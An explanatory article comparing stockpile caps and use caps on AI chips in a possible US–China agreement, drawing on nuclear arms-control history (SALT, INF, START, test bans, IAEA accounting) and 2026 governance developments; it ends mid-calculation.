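# Limiting stockpiles or limiting use in arms control for AI

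## What stockpile limits and use limits are

In arms control, rival states agree to restrict their weapons, or what they do with them, and let one another check compliance. The treaties on long-range nuclear weapons that the United States signed with the Soviet Union, and later with Russia, mostly capped the number of launchers and warheads each side could have deployed at one time. Researchers, companies and some officials now discuss a comparable agreement on artificial intelligence, above all between the United States and China, the two countries that build the most advanced systems. The specialised chips used to build and run AI are easier to count than the software, which anyone with a copy can duplicate. Each chip is a physical object that costs tens of thousands of dollars, and the most capable systems need thousands of them working together in a data centre.

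A treaty could restrict AI chips in two ways. A stockpile limit caps how much of something a party may hold at one time. For example, each party might be allowed to own up to a million chips of a given performance and use them as it pleased. A use limit caps activity over a period. A party could own any number of chips, but it would have to keep the computation in each training run, or the computation its chips do each second, below an agreed limit.

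### Stocks and flows

A taxi firm might own 50 cars that together drive 300,000 kilometres a month. The cars are a stock, which someone could count at a single moment, while the kilometres are a flow, which has to be measured over a period of time. The firm also buys five new cars a year, and these purchases are a flow that adds to the stock. A city council that wanted less taxi traffic could cap either the cars or the kilometres. If it capped the cars, the firm would run double shifts. If it capped the kilometres instead, the firm could keep as many cars as it liked but would have to let someone read the odometers.

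The number of AI chips that a company or state owns is a stock. Factories add to it, and breakdown and obsolescence subtract from it. The work the chips do, whether training or inference, is a flow. Strictly speaking, a cap on chip manufacture also limits a flow, although its purpose is to hold down the stock.

Model weights, the numbers that make up a finished AI model, are also a stock, but they are hard to limit by treaty. The weights of even a very large model fit on a few disks, and copying them costs almost nothing and leaves the original intact.

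A state can fire each missile only once, so its stockpile is also the most it can fire. But a chip can run continuously for years, so the number of chips a state has limits only how fast it can compute.

### Training, inference and FLOP

A language model starts as billions of weights set more or less at random. In training, a program feeds the model a batch of text, measures how badly it predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The program repeats these steps a great many times. A training run is the whole computation that creates or substantially changes a model in this way. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs, either for customers or within the company that developed it, such as when its engineers use the model to write code.

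The boundary between training and inference is less clear than these definitions suggest. Much recent training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and the training program adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. Producing those answers is the same computation as inference, even though it is part of training.

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation such as a multiplication, and engineers count FLOP to measure total computation. FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip or data centre performs those operations. A common rule of thumb is that inference takes about 2 FLOP per weight for each token and training takes about 6, because training works backwards through the model as well as forwards. In models that activate only some of their weights for each token, only the active weights count. Training a model of 400 billion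 weights on 16 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Running the same model takes about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so the computation used to train it could generate about 48 trillion tokens of output.

Chips differ in speed, so a treaty that counted every chip equally would favor whoever bought the fastest ones. The H100-equivalent instead measures each chip's speed relative to an Nvidia H100, which performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, meaning that each number in the calculation takes up 16 binary digits. A chip two and a half times as fast counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents. The unit leaves out other features that affect performance. Nvidia's H200, for example, has the same peak arithmetic rate as the H100 and so counts as one, but its larger and faster memory makes it better at inference.

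### From chips to computation

One equation connects the two kinds of limit:

computation = chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

The number of operations a chip performs at its peak rate is that rate times the number of seconds it runs. Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so the peak rate must be multiplied by the utilisation, the fraction of it that the chip achieves on average. Multiplying by the number of chips gives the total for the data centre. If the number of chips or the utilisation changes, one does this calculation for each period separately and adds up the results.

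Running 10,000 H100-equivalents at 50% utilisation for 90 days provides about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train the 400-billion-weight model described above. Their combined peak is 10,000 × 10^15 = 10^19 FLOP/s, so at 50% utilisation they perform 5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and 90 days contain about 7.8 million seconds.

A developer can reach the same total computation with 30,000 chips in 30 days or with 2,500 chips in a little under a year. An ownership cap is a stockpile limit on the total computing power of a party's chips. It limits the combined speed of the chips but not their utilisation or running time, so a patient owner can still reach any total. A training threshold is an amount of computation above which a run must be declared or approved, or is forbidden. It applies to the product of chips, speed, utilisation and time, and the owner can choose how to combine them. A cap on inference in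 FLOP/s limits the product of chips, speed and utilisation at each moment.

An inspector can also use the equation to find a ceiling. At 100% utilisation, the 10,000 chips could do at most 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP in the 90 days, regardless of what their owner reports. The ceiling depends on the number format. An H100 runs about twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, so a developer who can train in 8-bit gets more operations from the same chips, although each is less precise. A treaty would have to specify which format it uses to count operations.

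### Whether declarations are correct and complete

Suppose a state declares one data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents and reports that it used them only for inference during the last 90 days. An inspector has to check whether the declaration is correct, meaning that the building holds the stated number and type of chips and that they did only inference. The inspector also has to check whether the declaration is complete, because the state may own a second data centre that it never mentioned. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear programmes, also uses the words "correct" and "complete" in its work.

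Checking whether a declaration is correct requires different evidence from checking whether it is complete. To check correctness, inspectors visit a declared site and compare what they find with what the owner reported. Visits to declared sites cannot establish completeness, so inspectors must also look for signs of chips elsewhere and judge how likely it is that a hidden site would have escaped notice.

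Some of the work on correctness has begun. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware firm amodo, gives examples of claims a developer might have to prove. These include that certain chips are doing only inference and no training, that the model running on them is a specific one that has passed agreed tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. The firm builds such tools, so it has an interest in presenting them as promising, and its pilot covers a single rack of H200 chips. Its examples all concern chips the inspector already knows about. To find other chips, the firm would rely on intelligence services, whistleblowers and audits.

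Verifying a use limit still requires searching for hidden chips, because a state that complies fully at its declared data centre can carry out a forbidden training run at an undeclared one.

### What governments and companies agreed to in 2026

The politics of AI changed quickly in the second half of 2026, but by early December neither governments nor companies had agreed on a numerical limit for chips or their use.

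On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reported 1,224 signatures and read the letter as a call to prepare mechanisms, not to slow down immediately. By September the letter had more than 1,300 signatures and the endorsement of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by the think tank Center for American Progress. The signatories did not define the mechanisms, so either a cap on chips or a cap on training would meet their request.

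A pacing agreement could also be based on a property of the finished model rather than on the chips or computation used to build it. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models, a measure of how well they predict text.

The companies made their own commitment on 29 September, when President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers: internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor, and a board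 committee to oversee the whole. An external auditor is a step towards inspection, but this one would examine a company's safety controls, and there is no agreed total of chips or computation for it to compare with the company's records.

Even these duties are weakly worded. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, in Homeland Security News Wire, compares the pact with the binding agreements that CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment, negotiates with companies. Its writer worked on those agreements. The pact's signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, wording that a government lawyer would strike out because nobody could show a breach of it. The word "will" appears only in the promise to meet regularly and set standards. At a later meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor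 by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Those deadlines are the only figures in the White House's account of the meeting.

Between governments, the main step was the dialogue that the United States and China announced on 25 and 26 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes closely matching statements from both capitals, which say that the two sides will exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. In mid-November that channel was not yet working, and senior officials still relied on contacting one another directly, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*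 (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. That rule covers how armed forces use AI, but it sets no amount, so it is not a use limit in the sense of a cap on computation.

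The existing restrictions on chips were American export controls, which Washington imposes unilaterally and China opposes. Bessent told reporters that the H200 remained the most advanced Nvidia chip Chinese buyers could get under licence. On 16 November the US Commerce Department also restricted remote access, by which Chinese firms rent computing power from data centres abroad. The restriction on remote access addresses a problem that any ownership cap would face, since a party can use chips it does not own.

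Some observers doubt that countries can agree on a binding limit at all. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, argued in July that mutually binding agreements "with real teeth" were probably not possible for now. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026) recommends that each country improve its own safety practices and share some of what it learns, and warns against trading safety measures for looser chip controls. The autumn's results fit his forecast. Bessent had said in September that the United States could not pause because China would not. The Center for American Progress replies that talks on pacing need only a shared fear of losing control of AI, not trust, and proposes starting with an agreed definition of a genuine security threat.

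Chips are a contentious issue in any such talks. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, combined his call for pacing with a call to block chip sales to China. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that Beijing is likely to weigh the competitive consequences of such a proposal as well as its safety benefits.

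## How nuclear agreements counted weapons and limited activity

Governments have not agreed on numerical limits for AI chips or their use, but American and Soviet negotiators spent decades setting such limits for nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) sorts nuclear agreements into three groups. The two superpowers limited their own arsenals, almost all other states promised not to build nuclear weapons, and many states restricted nuclear tests. The first group limited stockpiles and the third limited use. To check the promise not to build weapons, inspectors had to know both how much uranium and plutonium a state held and what it did with them.

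### Launchers in satellite photographs

SALT I, the first agreement to cap long-range missiles, counted launchers rather than missiles. Launchers were the silos (concrete shafts) that hold intercontinental ballistic missiles, or ICBMs, and the launch tubes on submarines. The 1972 text, reproduced in Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (2021), barred both sides from starting to build fixed land-based launchers after 1 July 1972. That froze the United States at 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union at 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. At sea, the United States could have up to 710 tubes on 44 modern submarines, and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62. To exceed its existing total (656 tubes for the United States, 740 for the Soviet Union), a side had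 to dismantle one older launcher for each tube it added.

SALT I set higher ceilings for the Soviet Union than for the United States in every category. The United States accepted this partly because it had more bombers and had begun to fit several warheads to a single missile, and the agreement counted neither bombers nor warheads.

Analysts could count missile silos in satellite photographs because a silo takes months to dig and cannot move, whereas a missile can be stored out of sight in a shed. Each side checked the other only by national technical means, which were its own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence. Both promised not to interfere with the other's means and not to conceal anything deliberately. The American delegation stated for the record that the promise not to conceal mattered especially where submarines were fitted out or berthed, since a roof over the dock would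 hide the missile tubes.

Some weapons did not fit this method. The Americans wanted to ban ICBMs on mobile launchers because they would be hard to verify. The Soviet delegation refused, and the United States settled for stating that it would regard such missiles as inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. The two sides also agreed not to convert launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but never agreed on how large a heavy missile was. The United States announced its own definition, which did not bind the Soviet Union. When the Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, which was much larger than the missile it replaced, the United States could complain but had no agreed size limit to cite.

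Even a silo's purpose could be unclear. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, written by a critic of the agreement, lists the construction of "special-purpose silos" among the alleged Soviet breaches. The Soviet Union said they were underground launch-control posts. American analysts could count the new shafts at once but needed more time and evidence to work out what they were for.

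SALT I also allowed both sides to modernise their missiles. During the 1970s they replaced single-warhead missiles with missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at its own target. The number of launchers hardly changed, but the number of warheads rose by thousands. SALT II, signed in 1979, was meant to limit this growth. According to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), a history from a Vienna research centre, the treaty allowed each side 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, of which at most 1,200 could be launchers for multiple-warhead missiles, with at most 820 of those on land. The Soviet Union then invaded Afghanistan and the United States never ratified the treaty, but both sides formally observed its main limits until 1986, according to the encyclopaedia article *SALT Treaties*.

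### Inspectors at the factory gate

The next treaty to take effect set its limit at zero. The U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* contains the 1987 text, in which the two sides agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres within three years, and a history of the talks. A limit of zero is easier to check than a higher ceiling because an inspector who finds one missile has found a breach and does not need to know how many others there are.

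The main Soviet missile in this class, the SS-20, was mobile and easy to hide, so satellites were not enough to verify compliance. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations, and inspectors checked the lists in visits 30 to 90 days after the treaty entered into force. In the first three years they could also make up to 20 short-notice visits a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. They watched crews burn the missile stages or cut the missiles in half. By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* puts the American share at 846 and the Soviet share at 1,846.

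The parties also needed to know that nobody was building replacements. The Soviet Union still made the SS-25, a permitted ICBM with a stage that looked from the outside like part of the SS-20. The United States therefore obtained the right to keep inspectors at the gates of a plant that made such missiles for up to 13 years, and it chose the one at Votkinsk, near the Urals. Thirty Soviet inspectors moved to Utah in June 1988 to watch the Hercules plant, which had made the American Pershing II. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* describes how they examined every departing vehicle that was long enough to hold a banned missile. They could ignore shorter vehicles, which made up most of the traffic, and did not have to enter the workshops. The inspectors were monitoring a factory's output to enforce a limit on the number of missiles each country held.

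All inspections under the INF Treaty ended on 1 June 2001, although the ban remained, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The United States later accused Russia of deploying a ground-launched cruise missile with a forbidden range and gave this as its reason for leaving, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The INF Treaty Officially Died Today*. American intelligence had found the missile without inspectors on the ground, but the United States could not bring Russia back into compliance. Russia made its own accusations. The commission for settling such disputes failed to resolve them, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Mayhew and colleagues conclude that states should raise complaints early and, where possible, in private, because positions harden once a dispute is public.

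### Warheads attributed to each missile

START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, returned to ceilings but applied them to warheads as well as missiles. According to the treaty text in *START I Treaty*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit group, each side could have 6,000 warheads on no more than 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers. At most 4,900 of those warheads could be on missiles, including no more than 1,540 on heavy ICBMs and 1,100 on mobile ICBMs. The ceilings came down in stages, with warheads limited to 9,150 after three years, 7,950 after five and 6,000 after seven.

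Warheads are small and sit under the missile's nose cone, where satellites can't count them, so negotiators assigned a fixed number to each type of missile. Every missile of an existing type counted as carrying the number of warheads listed for that type in an agreed database, even if it carried fewer. For a new type, the number was the most re-entry vehicles it had carried in a flight test. A re-entry vehicle is the shell that protects one warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. If a missile performed the maneuver for releasing a re-entry vehicle during a test but didn't release one, that still counted as a re-entry vehicle.

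The treaty also set a minimum warhead count for many new missiles, so that a state could not test a large missile with one warhead and later add more. The minimum was 40% of the missile's throw-weight (roughly, the weight it can deliver), divided by the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on it and rounded down. For example, a missile with a throw-weight of 4,000 kilograms and a lightest re-entry vehicle of 300 kilograms would count as at least five warheads, because 40% of 4,000 is 1,600, and 1,600 divided by 300 is about 5.3.

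The rules for bombers were cruder. The first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each, and the first 180 Soviet ones as eight. Most other nuclear bombers counted as one.

These numbers could be wrong for any particular missile or bomber, but each side could check them. Flight tests were hard to hide, and START required both sides to share most of the measurements that their missiles transmitted in flight. Once each type had its number, a count of launchers gave a ceiling for the warheads on missiles. The treaty also let a state lower the number for some existing types, within limits. A state that lowered it by more than two warheads per missile had to destroy the platform that held the re-entry vehicles and fit a new one, so that it could not quickly put the warheads back.

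The two sides checked compliance with satellites, on-site inspections and permanent monitoring at missile plants, under a 74-page inspection protocol. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy group, says the treaty was fully implemented in 2001. The United States and Russia agreed in the preamble to their next major treaty that the reductions had been achieved.

### New START and its expiry

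That treaty, New START, entered into force in 2011. Article II of NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* lists its three ceilings: 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the ceiling of 800 was meant to limit "break out". A state with many empty launchers in reserve could otherwise have loaded them and exceeded the other two ceilings before its rival could respond.

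New START counted the actual warheads on each deployed missile instead of using an assigned number. Each side told the other how many warheads each deployed missile carried. Inspectors could arrive at a base at short notice, choose one missile and count its warheads. The hosts could cover the re-entry vehicles to protect their design, as long as inspectors could still count them. The treaty allowed up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites that held only non-deployed ones. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier. Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left Votkinsk, so that American satellites could follow it.

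Each bomber counted as one warhead, although it could carry 16 to 20. Neither side normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers, so inspectors would have found none to count, and the negotiators agreed on an arbitrary number instead.

The choice of rule made a large difference. For example, a force might have 60 American bombers that can each carry 20 long-range nuclear cruise missiles, and 400 silo-based missiles that each now carry one warhead but are of a type START counted as three.

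| Counting rule | 400 missiles | 60 bombers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I: launchers | 400 | not counted | 400 launchers |
| START: assigned warheads | 1,200 | 600 | 1,800 warheads |
| New START: warheads on missiles, one per bomber | 400 | 60 | 460 warheads |
| The most the force could carry | 1,200 | 1,200 | 2,400 warheads |

The New START total is less than a fifth of what the force could carry. The rule was still useful to both governments because they could verify it and it applied equally to them.

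The United States and Russia both met New START's limits by the February 2018 deadline. The pandemic stopped inspections in 2020 and the war in Ukraine disrupted them further, leaving each side to rely largely on its own intelligence, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026). Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. In September 2025 it proposed that both sides keep to the central limits for a year after the treaty ended, but the United States did not respond. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

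No treaty has replaced it. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no date and did not mention negotiations to reduce arsenals. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) also reports that China has consistently rejected three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. A common ceiling would allow China to build up, while a proportional cut would preserve its disadvantage. Any stockpile limit between parties with unequal arsenals raises this problem.

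### Why counting was enough

Counting worked for these weapons partly because missiles, silos and bombers are separate objects, so two governments could agree on what counted as one. START and New START also specified when a new object began to count. Under START, a new silo counted once workers had poured its concrete or 12 months after they started digging, whichever came first.

The numbers also changed slowly. Silos and submarines took so long to build that an inspection every few months, or a satellite pass every few days, would reveal an increase before it altered the balance. Designs changed slowly too, but still fast enough that SALT I's launcher count became a poor guide to the number of warheads within a few years.

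Nuclear weapons also mattered when they were not used, because each side kept its missiles to deter the other. Each side therefore worried about the size and readiness of the other's arsenal, and a limit on arsenals addressed that worry directly.

Finally, the treaties didn't need provisions for detecting the use of nuclear weapons. If one side had launched its missiles at the other, everyone would have known within the hour, and the treaty would no longer have mattered. Negotiators could rely on deterrence to prevent use and concentrate on counting weapons.

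Even so, neither START nor New START tracked or limited warheads after their owner had taken them off missiles and put them in storage. The treaties covered deployed weapons because those were the most urgent threat and because launchers, unlike stored warheads, were large enough to check.

### Limits on nuclear tests

A ban on nuclear tests is a use limit because it restricts an activity. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all tests. They could detect explosions in the air from the radioactive debris, but seismologists of the time could not always distinguish the seismic waves of an underground explosion from those of an earthquake. The United States wanted to send inspectors to some of the doubtful sites. By early 1963 it was asking for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union was offering three. Khrushchev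 regarded inspections as a cover for spying, while Kennedy had to persuade a Senate that suspected the Soviet Union would cheat.

The United States and the Soviet Union could not settle a disagreement over a few inspections, so they dropped the part of the ban that required them. The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side could detect them from afar. It left underground tests legal, and testing continued there.

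The United States and the Soviet Union added a numerical threshold in 1974, when they agreed not to test any weapon underground with a yield above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. To enforce a threshold, an observer has to measure an explosion's yield, whereas a complete ban only requires showing that an explosion took place. The magnitude of the seismic signal rises by only about three-quarters of a unit for each tenfold increase in yield, so an error of 0.3 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by a factor of about 2.5. The rock at the main Soviet test site transmitted seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada. Analysts who applied Nevada's relationship between magnitude and yield to Soviet tests therefore overestimated their yields, and for years American officials accused Moscow of exceeding the limit.

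The two governments resolved this by measuring explosions directly. In a joint experiment in 1988, each sent a team to place instruments beside an explosion at the other's test site, and a 1990 protocol allowed such measurements for tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The threshold treaty entered into force in December 1990, sixteen years after it was signed and a few weeks after the last Soviet test. A limit on computation in a training run would likewise require inspectors to have an estimate accurate enough to tell a run just under the limit from one just over it.

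The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would forbid all nuclear explosions. About 300 stations worldwide now listen for explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. But the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. Eight of them had not done so when Baker wrote, and Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023. Baker finds no clear case of a violation of the test bans that did take effect, in large part because every explosion produces a signal that crosses borders whether or not the testing state cooperates.

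### Accounting for uranium and plutonium

Most states have never had nuclear weapons, and under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 they promised not to acquire any. They may still run reactors, but the uranium and plutonium in a civil programme can also be used in a bomb. The treaty therefore lets a state hold any amount of this material, but the state must declare all of it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that none has gone missing.

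Their method resembles the stock-taking of a shop:

missing material = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kilograms of plutonium, receives 900 and ships out 850. It should have 450 kilograms left, but it finds only 447. The IAEA calls the missing 3 kilograms "material unaccounted for". It treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a state to make a first bomb, so 3 kilograms would be too little for a weapon, but the loss would still need an explanation.

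The explanation is often measurement error. Some material sticks to pipes, and every scale and chemical analysis is slightly off. At a large plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, an error of 1% is 80 kilograms, or ten times what the agency counts as enough for one bomb. Accounting alone cannot rule out a diversion there. Inspectors also seal containers and install cameras, then check the seal numbers and recordings to confirm that nobody has opened a store since their last visit.

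The accounts combine a stock with flows. An inspector who weighed only the plutonium in storage would find 447 kilograms but could not tell whether any was missing. Compute accounting at a data centre would rest on the same kind of balance, except that idle chip time, unlike unused plutonium, leaves nothing to measure later. An inspector would therefore have to compare the declared work with the most the chips could have done in that time.

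The accounts also cover only declared plants. In the years before 1991, Iraq came close to building a bomb while the IAEA regularly inspected the facilities Iraq had declared. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement under which states declare more sites and inspectors can visit suspect ones much more easily.

### Production, stocks and breakout time

A state's nuclear programme can follow every rule and still be able to produce a bomb within a few weeks. The IAEA considered this when deciding how often to inspect. It aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, because a state could quickly turn either into weapon parts. For low-enriched uranium, which needs more processing, it allows about a year. Governments later applied the same reasoning to whole programmes when they discussed breakout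 time, which usually means the time a state would need, once it decided to cheat or leave an agreement, to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. If detection and response take longer than that, the state could make the uranium before anyone stopped it.

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six major powers based its limits on breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb. American officials estimated this at two to three months and wanted at least a year. Breakout time depended on several quantities, so the agreement capped more than one. Iran could hold no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, and could enrich it to no more than 3.67% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. It could use no more than 5,060 centrifuges for enrichment, all of the oldest type.

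Both caps were necessary to limit how quickly Iran could make a bomb. Three hundred kilograms of the gas contain about 203 kilograms of uranium, and 3.67% of that is about 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA estimates that a bomb takes 25 kilograms, so the permitted stock held less than a third of what Iran needed. The rest would have had to come from natural uranium, which takes much more work to enrich. Making one bomb's worth from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment work, and starting with the permitted stock would have saved Iran about a fifth of them. Each of the old centrifuges does a little under one unit a year, so the permitted 5,060 would have taken about a year. Having 10,000 centrifuges would have cut that time by about half, and a larger stock of enriched uranium would have reduced the work each machine had to do.

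Centrifuges, like AI chips, are a stock of machines, and their number limits how fast a state can enrich uranium. The cap on enrichment level instead restricted how Iran used the machines. IAEA inspectors reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits until the United States withdrew in May 2018. Iran exceeded the 300-kilogram limit in July 2019, and by June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, most of the way to weapons grade.

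A proposed treaty on fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain an explosion, has been stuck for three decades on whether to limit only new production or existing stocks as well. In 1993 the United Nations General Assembly called for a ban on producing such material for weapons. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and India have favoured a ban on future production only. Pakistan wants the treaty to cover existing stocks too, because it believes that India has more material and that a halt in production would make the gap permanent. Since 2009 Pakistan has blocked negotiations at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus. In an agreement on AI, a ban on making new chips would likewise leave existing stocks in place, so a country with fewer chips would have reason to resist it.

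### Limits that depend on purpose

For some goods, whether a state has broken the rules depends on what it intends to do with them as well as how much it holds or makes. Armies used chlorine as a weapon in 1915, but it also purifies water and goes into plastics, so no government would agree to give it up. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, therefore defines a chemical weapon by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as one unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, research or medicine, and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. A state may keep tonnes of chlorine at a waterworks but may not put any in an artillery shell.

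Inspectors cannot observe intentions, so the drafters added limits that inspectors can check. The drafters placed the chemicals of most concern on three lists, called schedules. The first contains mainly warfare agents such as sarin, and a state may hold no more than one tonne of the chemicals on it in total, for research, medicine or protection. Companies that make chemicals with large civilian markets declare production above set quantities, and inspectors visit some of the plants to check whether the equipment and output match the declared business.

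The Chemical Weapons Convention has been more successful at eliminating declared stockpiles than at preventing use. By July 2023, its members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but international investigators later found that its air force had gone on to drop sarin and chlorine. Syria had left part of its sarin programme out of its declaration, and the chlorine was a legal industrial product until Syrian forces put it in bombs.

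The superpowers had already tried a limit by purpose in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against missiles. The number of radars would have been a poor measure of capability, because one large radar can do the work of several small ones. Agreed statements attached to the treaty instead limited a radar's power multiplied by its antenna area, to three million watt-square metres for certain large radars. They exempted radars used to track objects in space or as national technical means of verification. The Soviet Union later built a very large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, and claimed that it was for tracking objects in space. Its position and direction suggested that it was for early warning of missile attack, which the treaty did not allow there. Both sides could estimate the radar's size from photographs, but they argued about its purpose for most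 of a decade, until Moscow admitted the breach in 1989. A rule that permitted inference but forbade training on the same chips would invite a similar dispute unless inspectors could reliably tell the two apart.

### How well the checks worked

Baker compared the records of all three groups of nuclear treaties and found that the strongest widely used system of checks in each had no known major failure. Arsenal treaties (INF, START and New START) combined data exchanges with inspections, civil programmes had IAEA inspections with the Additional Protocol, and tests were monitored by a global network of sensors. A few states attempted serious violations, and these systems detected every known attempt. This evidence is limited because few attempts are known and any undiscovered violations would be missing from the record.

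Weaker inspection systems were less effective. Early IAEA inspections repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, although other governments discovered the weapons programmes behind these facilities, or the states running the programmes abandoned them, before any produced a bomb. The strong systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA first inspected research reactors and later covered every nuclear facility in a country, and the superpowers accepted inspectors for intermediate-range missiles before accepting them for the more important long-range missiles.

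Baker applies this history to AI, but considers only rules on training with large numbers of specialised chips, checked by mechanisms on the chips. He argues that with preparation, the main difficulties would be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame, and inspections might cost about as much as those of civil nuclear plants, or less. That preparation includes developing ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets. He also recommends setting up a limited inspection system early, with powers that governments could extend quickly when they had the will.

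He acknowledges that states may accept only less burdensome checks for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they have given AI security a lower priority. The comparison also assumes that there will be time to strengthen weak checks. Governments strengthened the IAEA only after they learned how close Iraq had come to building a nuclear weapon, and they could do so because Iraq had not yet finished one. An AI agreement that began with weak checks would need a similar warning before a forbidden training run was complete.

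## Choosing between a cap on chips and a cap on their use

An AI agreement could limit how many AI chips factories make, how many chips each party owns, which model weights each party holds, or what the parties do with their chips. For example, the parties might agree that factories will ship no more than ten million H100-equivalents a year, that no party will own more than one million, that nobody will keep the weights of a model that has failed an agreed safety test, or that no training run will exceed 10^26 FLOP.

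Any limit that depends on chips needs a list of the chips it covers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, says this applies to thresholds in both FLOP and FLOP/s, and leaves consumer graphics cards out of its analysis. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of 33 H100s. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would cover any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in computing power or memory. At that ratio, about 50 gaming cards would reach the computing threshold, so whether inspectors had to worry about them would depend on the definition of an AI chip.

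### What a million chips can do in a year

Suppose a treaty allows each party to own one million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies had roughly 1.16 million at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they used abroad, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI, quoted in the newsletter *Weekly*. At 50% utilisation, a year's computation on one million comes to:

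1,000,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.5 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP

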